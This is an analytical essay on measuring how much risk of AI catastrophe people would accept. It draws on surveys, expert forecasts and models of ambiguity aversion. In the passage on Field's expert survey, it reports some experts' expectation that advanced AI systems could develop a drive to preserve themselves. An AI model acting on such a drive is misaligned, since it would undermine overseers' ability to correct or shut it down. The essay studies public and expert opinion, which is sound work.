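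Proposed new versions of the game would not tell players the number of rounds or the probabilities, which would make it more like the decision about AI. Researchers could also let one player's bad luck end the earnings of a whole group, including players who had always played safe. If people took fewer risks in that version, that would suggest they accept less risk for others than for themselves.

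### What people say about asteroids and what governments spend

Governments spend money on preventing extinction, and for asteroids we can compare their budgets with polls. In the poll cited by Chevalier, 60% of Americans put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all. But when Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, it provided little money for the search at first. The asteroid defence budget for 2025 was roughly $300 million, or less than a dollar per American. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing.

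The people in the poll may not have meant what they said, or they may have wanted NASA to pay for asteroid defence by cutting other missions rather than through higher taxes. Americans also never vote on asteroid defence by itself. They choose between candidates who disagree about many things, so a politician can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't decide anyone's vote. The same applies to opinions about AI, because few voters put it among their main concerns.

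Voters may also think that governments already do much more to prevent extinction than they do. The median American thought that 2% of world income was already going towards preventing it, which would be more than $2 trillion a year. People who believe that have little reason to demand a larger asteroid budget.

A small budget may also be enough to achieve most of the possible reduction in asteroid risk. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. If a cheap method works, spending ten times as much might save few additional lives. Chevalier assumed that each dollar reduces the risk by the same amount when she calculated the low value per life from the spending. She acknowledges that the value would be higher if returns diminish.

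Insincere survey answers can't explain the gap between this figure and the usual VSL anyway, because both come largely from behaviour.

Countries also have a reason to let others pay to reduce shared risks. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because countries can make money by developing it while others hold back. She reported in September 2025 that the US government had maintained its asteroid budget for 2026 while cutting its spending on AI risk. The cut may show that the government gave AI safety a low priority, but it is poor evidence that voters would accept a high risk of catastrophe.

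## Separating how likely people think catastrophe is from how much risk they accept

Suppose a country votes on whether to pause advanced AI permanently. People should support the pause if they expect a higher risk of catastrophe than the most they would accept (p*). To use invented figures, someone who expects a 1% risk and accepts 0.5% will vote for the pause, and so will someone who expects 20% and accepts 10%. The second voter accepts 20 times as much risk as the first, but nobody could tell this from their votes. Even less can be inferred from a vote for a temporary pause, because a short delay can be worthwhile at almost any p*.

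If researchers convinced everyone that the risk was 5%, the second voter would change sides and the first would not. The same ambiguity affects a whole electorate. If 60% support the pause, everyone might accept a 5% risk, with 60% expecting more than that. Convincing them that the risk was only 1% would then end all support for the pause. Or everyone might expect a 5% risk, with 60% accepting only less than that. Convincing them that the risk was 1% would then change the minds of only those whose p* lies between 1% and 5%.

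Economists have this problem whenever they study choices under uncertainty. A student who leaves school early may dislike studying, or may expect a degree to bring little extra pay. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) pointed out that many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices. Economists usually assume that people hold particular expectations, then infer their preferences from their choices. Manski thought those assumptions were very hard to defend, and recommended asking people for their expectations as probabilities.

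Even when people say how likely they think catastrophe is, their choices don't always show how much risk they would accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given estimates of about 10–25% in interviews, while their companies kept developing AI. They may be willing to accept a risk that high. But someone who thinks rivals would build the same systems anyway may expect nearly the same risk if their own company stops, so their decision to continue would reveal little about their p*.

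### What the public expects

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to represent the population. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. About 13% of adults would say there was no chance.

People seem to rate extinction from AI as less likely when they answer in words than when they give a percentage. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 66% of Americans thought it was "not at all likely". If the two questions were comparable, at least 16% of the public would have to consider a chance of 15% or more "not at all likely". The earlier question may have covered a different period, but people's everyday worry about AI hardly changed between the surveys. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih,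 2026) describes another study, from June 2023, in which most of 402 Americans disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

Some people evidently regard a 15% chance of extinction from AI as low. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist, recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about this risk and put it at about 15%.

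The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked several hundred people recruited online for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was 2%. The researchers then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true odds and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up survey, the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list, and several people chose the lowest number remaining. Karger, who helps to run the institute, was not sure whether they misunderstood small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk was tiny.

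Working out p* from a vote would require choosing between these estimates. If everyone has the same p* and exactly half of them would give up AI for good, p* must equal the median risk that people expect. That median is 15% according to Rethink Priorities, 2% from the Forecasting Research Institute's first question, and 1 in 30 million from its second.

No national survey in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked for these percentages again. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still cites the 2023 survey for the public's estimates. Those estimates may well be out of date. When an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread in September 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that millions of people had just learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. Many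 of them might now give a pollster one of those numbers.

Recent polls mostly offer answers like "moderate" or "somewhat likely", which different people use for different probabilities. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults, 61% of whom thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, at least a tenth of the sample thought both outcomes were likely. Those answers can be consistent, because AI might destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but some respondents may have called anything they could imagine "somewhat likely".

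Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a newer percentage, though for a much smaller disaster. In May and June 2026, the public estimated a 35% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The earlier 15% for extinction is almost half of that, but few people would think extinction almost half as likely as an accident that kills 50 people. The comparison is rough because the two surveys were three years apart and covered different periods, but it is a reason to doubt that the 15% was a considered forecast.

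### What people mean by a percentage

When asked how likely an event is, many people answer 50% because they don't know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, note that people are more likely to explain a 50% answer than other answers by saying that they have no idea or that nobody can know. In a survey about AI, someone who answers this way would seem to think the risk of catastrophe is far higher than most people would accept, even though they have no definite expectation.

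Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 5,366 Dutch adults up to 18 questions about their chances of dying, catching flu and developing heart disease. When people typed in a number, 31% of the answers were exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, compared with only 5% when they clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%. Part of the drop occurred because it is hard to click on exactly 50.00%. After rounding to whole numbers, the shares were 32% for typed answers and 15% for clicked ones. The line helped people who were bad with numbers the most.

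A third group saw the same line, but a magnifier opened around the point they clicked so they could answer more precisely. In an earlier study, Bruine de Bruin and two colleagues magnified the range from 0% to 1% for people who chose a number in it. With the magnifier, fewer people answered zero, and the answers better predicted attitudes and reported behaviour. A survey about AI could use this method to distinguish people who expect a 0.1% risk from those who expect 1%.

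People's percentage estimates can be informative. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite research showing that Americans' average estimates of their own survival are close to the official life tables, and that individual estimates help predict who lives longer. But people can base those estimates on facts such as their age and whether they smoke. They have no similar experience to draw on for extinction, and may never have considered it before the interview. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but exaggerate its probability when asked to think about it.

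The Existential Risk Observatory tracks public awareness of AI risk without suggesting AI as an answer. It asks people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts them as aware only if they mention AI or something similar. This identifies people who already connect AI with extinction, but it does not measure how likely they think AI is to cause it.

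### How easily beliefs change

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on superintelligent AI. After his 13-minute talk, a moderator raised counterarguments and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded.

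The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

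This audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so it was not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker afterwards, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group of similar people who missed the talk, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments.

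Larger experiments avoid some of these problems. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online studies with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but people still worried more about bias and lost jobs. If support for a pause rose after such headlines, pollsters would still have to check whether fear of extinction was the reason.

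People who have studied the subject are much harder to persuade. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) rewarded specialists and skilled forecasters for sharing their best arguments during four months of discussion. Neither group changed the other's views much. This fits the Harvard result, where newcomers changed their views most. It also suggests that the public's expectations could change quickly while many people are hearing the arguments for the first time.

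A change in someone's estimate of the risk affects their vote only if the estimate crosses their limit, p*. If the estimate goes from 50% to 70%, a person with a p* of 5% would still vote to stop AI, and a person with a p* of 80% would still vote to go ahead. The Harvard survey did not ask what risk people would accept, so we don't know whether the talk also changed p*. The talk might have lowered it by making extinction seem worse or by making people doubt the benefits.

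### Rating risk and benefit separately

Researchers have begun to ask about the benefits of AI separately from its dangers. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, 2024) covers 71 possible developments, from medical care to warfare. According to *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025), 1,100 Germans each rated 15 of these developments on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and on whether they were good or bad overall.

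Perceived risk and benefit together explained more than 96% of the variation in the overall ratings, and benefit mattered more. The overall ratings did not vary significantly with how likely people thought a development was. Encouragingly, people seem able to separate how good a development would be from how likely it is. The result also suggests that people may refuse an AI gamble because the benefits don't appeal to them, rather than because they fear the risks. However, none of these ratings measures how likely people think catastrophe is. Someone who calls military AI "very risky" may think harm is likely, or may think it is unlikely but would be terrible.

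The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey mentioned earlier, which polled 2,519 Americans in October 2025, also asked them to rate AI's risks and benefits for society, for the average American and for themselves. While 48.6% chose one of the top two risk ratings for society, only 24.1% did so for themselves (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). About a quarter chose one of the top two benefit ratings in each case. People might therefore give a higher p* when asked what they would risk for themselves than when asked to decide for everyone, even though a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too.

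The age pattern is also relevant to p*. In the American survey, 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 rated the risk to society as high, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 or over. But the oldest group was also the least likely to see large benefits. Older people have the most to gain in the short run from life-saving medicine, but they would accept more risk for it only if they expected AI to provide it. However, respondents were rating AI in general, as in the survey's other questions.

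Separate ratings are still more informative than a forced choice. Between August 2023 and January 2026, a growing share of Americans called AI a "risk" rather than a "benefit" to them, according to Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts*. Americans may have come to see more danger, less benefit, or both. To learn about p*, researchers would also have to publish how many people gave each combination of risk and benefit ratings, because the difficulty of the choice for someone who sees high risk depends on how much benefit they also see.

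### Ways to separate expectations from tolerance

The most obvious remedy is to ask the same people what risk they expect and what risk they would accept. Researchers could then check whether those who expect more than they accept also vote for a permanent pause. But people who answer "fifty-fifty" to both questions would appear to be exactly at their limit. Others might decide how to vote first, then choose numbers that justify it. Both questions must also use the same format. Someone who says they expect a 2% risk and accept 1% might put the expected risk at 1 in 30 million if asked for odds instead of a percentage.

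The two questions must also concern the same kind of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Rapid progress would probably bring larger benefits too. Unless both questions specify the same pace of progress, a respondent might imagine slow progress when estimating the danger but a cure for every disease when naming an acceptable risk.

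Researchers can tell people to assume a particular risk instead of asking what they expect, but people may not believe the stated figure. Suppose two people both have a p* of 8%, but one believes the real risk is zero and the other believes it is 12%. Suppose also that each judges the risk to be the average of their own belief and the survey's figure. The first will accept a stated risk of up to 16%, because the average of zero and 16% is 8%. The second will accept only 4%. Their answers would differ fourfold even though their tolerance is the same. Across a sample, this would make worried people look more cautious than they are and unworried people look less cautious.

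Describing an imaginary country with a similar technology might make it easier for people to take the stated risk as given, but it could also make them care less about the victims. A simpler precaution is to ask people afterwards what risk they had in mind.

Randomly assigning the probability each person is shown solves part of the problem. Prior beliefs should then be similar in every group, so a difference in support must come from the number in the question. But if people don't fully believe that number, they will still seem less sensitive to risk than they are. As an invented example, suppose support falls from 60% to 50% when the stated risk rises from 1% to 5%, but the average risk people believe rises only from 4% to 6%. Support falls by 2.5 points for each percentage point of stated risk, but by 5 points for each percentage point of believed risk.

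When support barely changes with the stated risk, asking people what risk they had in mind would also help explain why. If the risk they believe in is the same in every group, they are ignoring the researchers' number. If it rises with the stated risk but support does not fall, they may be neglecting probability, or the limits on what they would accept may all lie outside the range of risks in the survey.

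The last remedy is to give people information about the risk and ask them again. If someone thought the risk was 20% and wanted to stop AI, but now thinks it is 8% and wants to go ahead, their p* is probably between 8% and 20%. If they still want to stop, their p* is probably below 8%. This works only if the information changes only people's estimates of the risk. An account of new safety methods might also increase their trust in AI companies or make the benefits seem closer. Researchers could test for this by asking about benefits and trust both times, and by giving another group unrelated information.

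They would also have to decide what to tell people about the size of the risk. There is no agreed figure. Kauk notes that AI researchers who answered the same question about extinction or permanent loss of power gave probabilities from 0% to 100%.

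## How people respond when experts disagree about the probability

An interviewer who wants to tell people the probability of an AI catastrophe has to choose which expert's estimate to use. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. People may accept less risk when experts disagree than when experts all agree on the average of those conflicting estimates. Their p* would then depend on both the size of the risk and how well it is known.

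### How far apart the experts are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each answered one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% for the general question about "future AI advances", as mentioned earlier, and also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years. It was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely from that cause than from AI in general. The more specific wording probably helped researchers imagine how a catastrophe could happen.

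Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were written from a doomer's perspective, and doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, so the result probably wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to volunteer. Grace agrees that the forecasts, which are now three years old, are unreliable.

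Field's survey of 111 experts suggests why they disagree. Some see AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. Knowing less may have made them less worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. The sample may not be representative, since only 10% of the people Field contacted responded and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship.

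As in the four-month exercise mentioned earlier, discussion did little to bring the two sides together in a smaller project in spring 2023. Over eight weeks, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics examined each other's arguments. Afterwards, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for severe harm to humanity from AI within a thousand years, including harms short of extinction. Survey respondents who saw only the figures for this century would think the experts were more divided about the long run than they are.

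Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. On average, they gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or lasting damage to democracy could each count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a much worse outcome, the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Their median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study broadly agreed on the typical amount of harm but disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes, which is the probability people need to compare with their p*.

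### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. If drawing a red ball wins $100, most people would rather draw from the first urn, and they still choose it if black wins instead.

No belief about the second urn can explain both choices. Someone who avoids it when red wins because they think it has fewer than 50 red balls must think it has more than 50 black ones, so they should choose it when black wins. People seem to prefer a known probability to an unknown or disputed one with the same average, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

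Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a simple model of this behaviour in 1989. In their model, a person considers several probabilities plausible, calculates what each option is worth under each of them, and judges each option by its lowest value. If the second urn could have between 40 and 60 red balls, the lowest chance of winning is 40% whichever colour wins, so the person prefers the known 50%.

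In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a less extreme model, in which the person also judges how likely each probability is to be correct. The person calculates the option's value under each probability, adjusts each value using a curve that flattens at higher values, and averages the results, weighted by those likelihoods. Because the curve flattens, a bad case lowers the average more than an equally good case raises it.

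### An even split between 0.1% and 20%

Suppose half of the experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and half put it at 20%, and a person thinks each half is equally likely to be right. (All the figures here are invented.) The person again scores the good AI future at 100 and the catastrophe at 0. Going ahead is worth 99.9 if the optimists are right and 80 if the pessimists are. The average is 89.95, which is also the value of going ahead with a known risk of 10.05%.

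Someone who judges by the worst case sees only the 80, and reacts as if the risk were known to be 20%. For the other model, we need a curve. One possibility is

φ(V) = 1 − 2^(−V/10)

on which every ten extra points count half as much as the ten before. It converts 99.9 to 0.99902 and 80 to 0.99609, which average 0.99756. A certain score of 86.8 would give the same result, so the person reacts as they would to a known risk of 13.2%. In effect, they give the pessimists a 66% chance of being right instead of 50%.

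| Person's p* for a known risk | Known risk of 10.05% | Disputed risk, extra weight on the bad case | Disputed risk, worst case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 12% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 15% | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 25% | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The dispute changes the decision only for people whose p* lies between 10.05% and 20%. If most people would accept only about 1%, as in the small forum poll, they should refuse whether or not the experts agree. One of the sceptics in the 2023 discussions similarly thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

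The two models differ more when few experts are pessimistic. If only one expert in ten says 20%, the average estimate falls to 2.1%. A person with the same curve then reacts as if the risk were 3.9%, but someone who judges by the worst case still reacts as if it were 20%. If the worst-case person also finds Yampolskiy's 99% plausible, almost nothing could persuade them to go ahead. The worst-case model's predictions therefore depend heavily on which experts a person takes seriously.

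*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 2026 survey of people who work in national security. In it, 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This result alone doesn't show whether they had in mind the average expert estimate or the most alarming one.

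### What people would pay to reduce a disputed risk

*The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (Nicolas Treich, 2010) shows that ambiguity aversion raises the VSL as long as extra money is worth more to people if they live than if they die. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if death were more likely than the average estimate implies. They therefore give less weight to being alive to enjoy their money, so giving some of it up for safety is a smaller sacrifice to them. The effect was small in the paper's numerical example.

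The invented example gives a similar result. For small changes in risk, the curve gives the pessimists' estimate about four times as much weight as the optimists', so the person acts as if the risk were 16%. If money is worthless to them after death, their VSL is 1.07 times what it would be without ambiguity aversion (0.8995 / 0.84).

But this 7% increase applies only if a safety programme removes the same number of percentage points of risk whichever experts are right. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk would remove two percentage points if the pessimists are right and only 0.01 if the optimists are. Since it helps most in the case that worries the ambiguity-averse person most, they would pay about 70% more for it than someone who isn't averse to ambiguity. AI safety research probably works more like this, so ambiguity aversion could have a large effect on what people would pay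 for it even if the effect on the VSL is small.

### When experts contradict each other

Two experts might agree that a risk is somewhere between 30% and 50%, or one might say 30% and the other 50%. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, calls the first case ambiguity and the second conflict. In 1999 Smithson suggested that people find conflict more disturbing than ambiguity, even when both give the same information. Gajdos and Vergnaud, in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, note that his experiments with students supported this.

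In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery and choose between pairs of experts who had checked collections of 20 works for forgeries. One pair might agree that 10 works were genuine, another might agree that between 8 and 12 were, and a third might disagree, with one expert saying 8 and the other 12. When people read summaries like these, they preferred experts who agreed on a number to those who agreed on a range in 84% of choices, and to those who disagreed in 82%. They preferred experts who agreed on a range to those who disagreed in 65%.

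This last preference fell to 57% when people saw the experts' verdicts on every artwork. Disagreement therefore bothered people less than uncertainty in general, and its effect depended on how the researchers presented it. The choices were hypothetical and involved paintings and middling probabilities, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect for extinction.

Disagreement among experts also affects professionals who price risks. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries, who charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and even more when the uncertainty came from disagreement. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) found that American insurers tended to charge more for conflicting estimates than for vague ones when insuring against floods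 and hurricanes, but less when insuring against house fires. An AI catastrophe is more like a hurricane than a house fire because it could harm everyone at once. But insurers also have a business reason to charge more for uncertain risks, since a mistaken probability could lose them money on thousands of policies.

Disagreement can also make people trust experts less. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* cites evidence that people see conflicting sources as untrustworthy, and that they dislike conflict most when probabilities are very low or very high. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found that people gave extra weight to experts who sounded certain, so such experts may have too much influence. In a survey about AI, an expert who confidently puts the risk at 99% or zero might therefore affect answers more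 than one who hesitantly puts it at 5%.

AI experts disagree with one another and are also uncertain about their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and individual experts' uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all its questions. A survey that gives only one number per expert would hide the individual uncertainty.

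People sometimes prefer a risk whose probability is uncertain to one whose probability is known. In *Hopes and Fears* (1999), Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson asked 266 business owners and managers about possible losses from climate change. Respondents tended to avoid ambiguity when the chance of a loss was below about 50%, and to prefer it when the chance was higher. When a loss is likely, ambiguity lets people hope that the true risk is lower.

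Neither model predicts this, because both always count ambiguity against an option. Since most AI researchers put the risk well below 50%, fear should usually be the stronger reaction to their disagreement. But the Harvard audience's median estimate after the talk was in the 60–80% range, and learning that other experts disagree might make people with estimates that high more willing to go ahead.

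### An error or a preference?

The statistician Howard Raiffa thought people should overcome ambiguity aversion. He pointed out that someone facing Ellsberg's second urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on and have a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. Critics of ambiguity aversion can make a similar argument about AI. If each group of experts is equally likely to be right, going ahead carries a 10.05% chance of catastrophe, and the disagreement doesn't make anyone more likely to die.

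Defenders can reply that nobody can toss a coin to change sides in the AI gamble. People may also have no good reason to think that each group is equally likely to be right. Explaining the supposed mistake doesn't always change people's choices. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave students arguments for and against the principle that Ellsberg's choices violate, and many students continued to violate it.

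Some apparent ambiguity aversion reflects a belief that the risk is higher. Smithson and colleagues found that people estimated that fewer artworks were genuine when the experts were vague or disagreed, and these lower estimates partly explained their choices. Someone who hears experts say 0.1% and 20% might likewise conclude that nobody understands the danger and that it could be 50%. That may be a reasonable inference, but an interviewer who wants to measure attitudes to ambiguity must separate those attitudes from such inferences.

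A disputed risk also gives people a reason to wait, because they might learn who is right. The person in the table with a p* of 15% scores life without AI at 85, and going ahead now has an expected score of 89.95. If they could first find out which experts were right, they would go ahead only if the optimists were, and their expected score would be (99.9 + 85) / 2 = 92.45. They should therefore wait if the delay would lower their score by less than 2.5 points, even if they don't mind ambiguity. They would not have this reason to wait if the experts agreed that the risk was 10.05%.

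But waiting may not settle the dispute soon. The 2023 discussion groups looked for evidence that could arrive by 2030 and bring their views closer together. They expected one of the best pieces they identified to close only about 5% of the gap.

### Uncertainty on both sides

Ambiguity-averse people should also consider the uncertainty about a world without AI. If the same person judges by the worst case, they refuse the AI gamble because it is worth 80, while life without AI is worth 85. But suppose experts also disagree about other dangers, such as nuclear war, and half put the chance of catastrophe without AI at 1% and half at 10%. In the worst case, life without AI is then worth only 0.9 × 85 = 76.5. If the experts' figures for the world with AI cover every kind of catastrophe, the person should now accept the gamble, because 80 is more than 76.5.

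The benefits of AI are uncertain too. If the good AI future might turn out to be worth only 90, the worst-case value of going ahead is 0.8 × 90 = 72, and the person should refuse again, even though their values haven't changed. A survey that mentions disagreement only about the danger from AI would make ambiguity aversion look like a reason to reject AI.

Deciding which estimates of risk and benefit to combine is harder. Rapid progress would probably increase both the danger and the benefits, so few experts may expect a future with the highest risk and the smallest benefits. People who judge by the worst case would still base their decision on that future if they thought it was plausible.

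The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert attributed about 30% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is slow, two-thirds if it is rapid, and the rest to other dangers. The institute planned to ask its panel about the benefits of AI next. Comparable forecasts of benefits and dangers would make it easier for a survey to present both fairly.

### What to show respondents

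Researchers could measure the effect of disagreement by describing the same AI future to three randomly assigned groups. They could tell the first group that the risk is 2.55%, the second that experts agree it is between 0.1% and 5%, and the third that half of the experts say 0.1% and half say 5%. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of vagueness, and comparing the last two would show the effect of conflict. These figures would work better than 0.1% and 20% if many people have a p* between 2.55% and 5%. With the wider range, the first group would be told the risk is about 10%, and people who would refuse that known risk can't show whether ambiguity would make them less willing to accept it.

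A survey that presents real experts' estimates to respondents should show how many experts gave each answer, not only the median or the two extremes. Of every 100 researchers in the 2023 survey, about 42 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, below 5%, 20 put it between 5% and 10%, 28 between 10% and 25%, and 10 at 25% or more. Respondents also need to know who the experts are. Among 59 attendees at a meeting on existential risk in February 2026, the median estimate for extinction or permanent loss of human power this century was 25%, five times the researchers' median.

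Numbers are clearer than words such as "very unlikely". Smithson describes a study in 24 countries in which people interpreted the probability terms in climate change reports as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Putting the numerical range beside the words reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Asking people afterwards what risk they had in mind would also help to identify ambiguity aversion. Someone who says 10%, but refuses a gamble they would accept if experts agreed the risk was 10%, is probably averse to ambiguity. The interviewer could then point out that the two gambles carry the same average risk and ask whether they want to change their answer. Someone who refuses and says 30% may have done so because they think AI is more dangerous than the average expert does.
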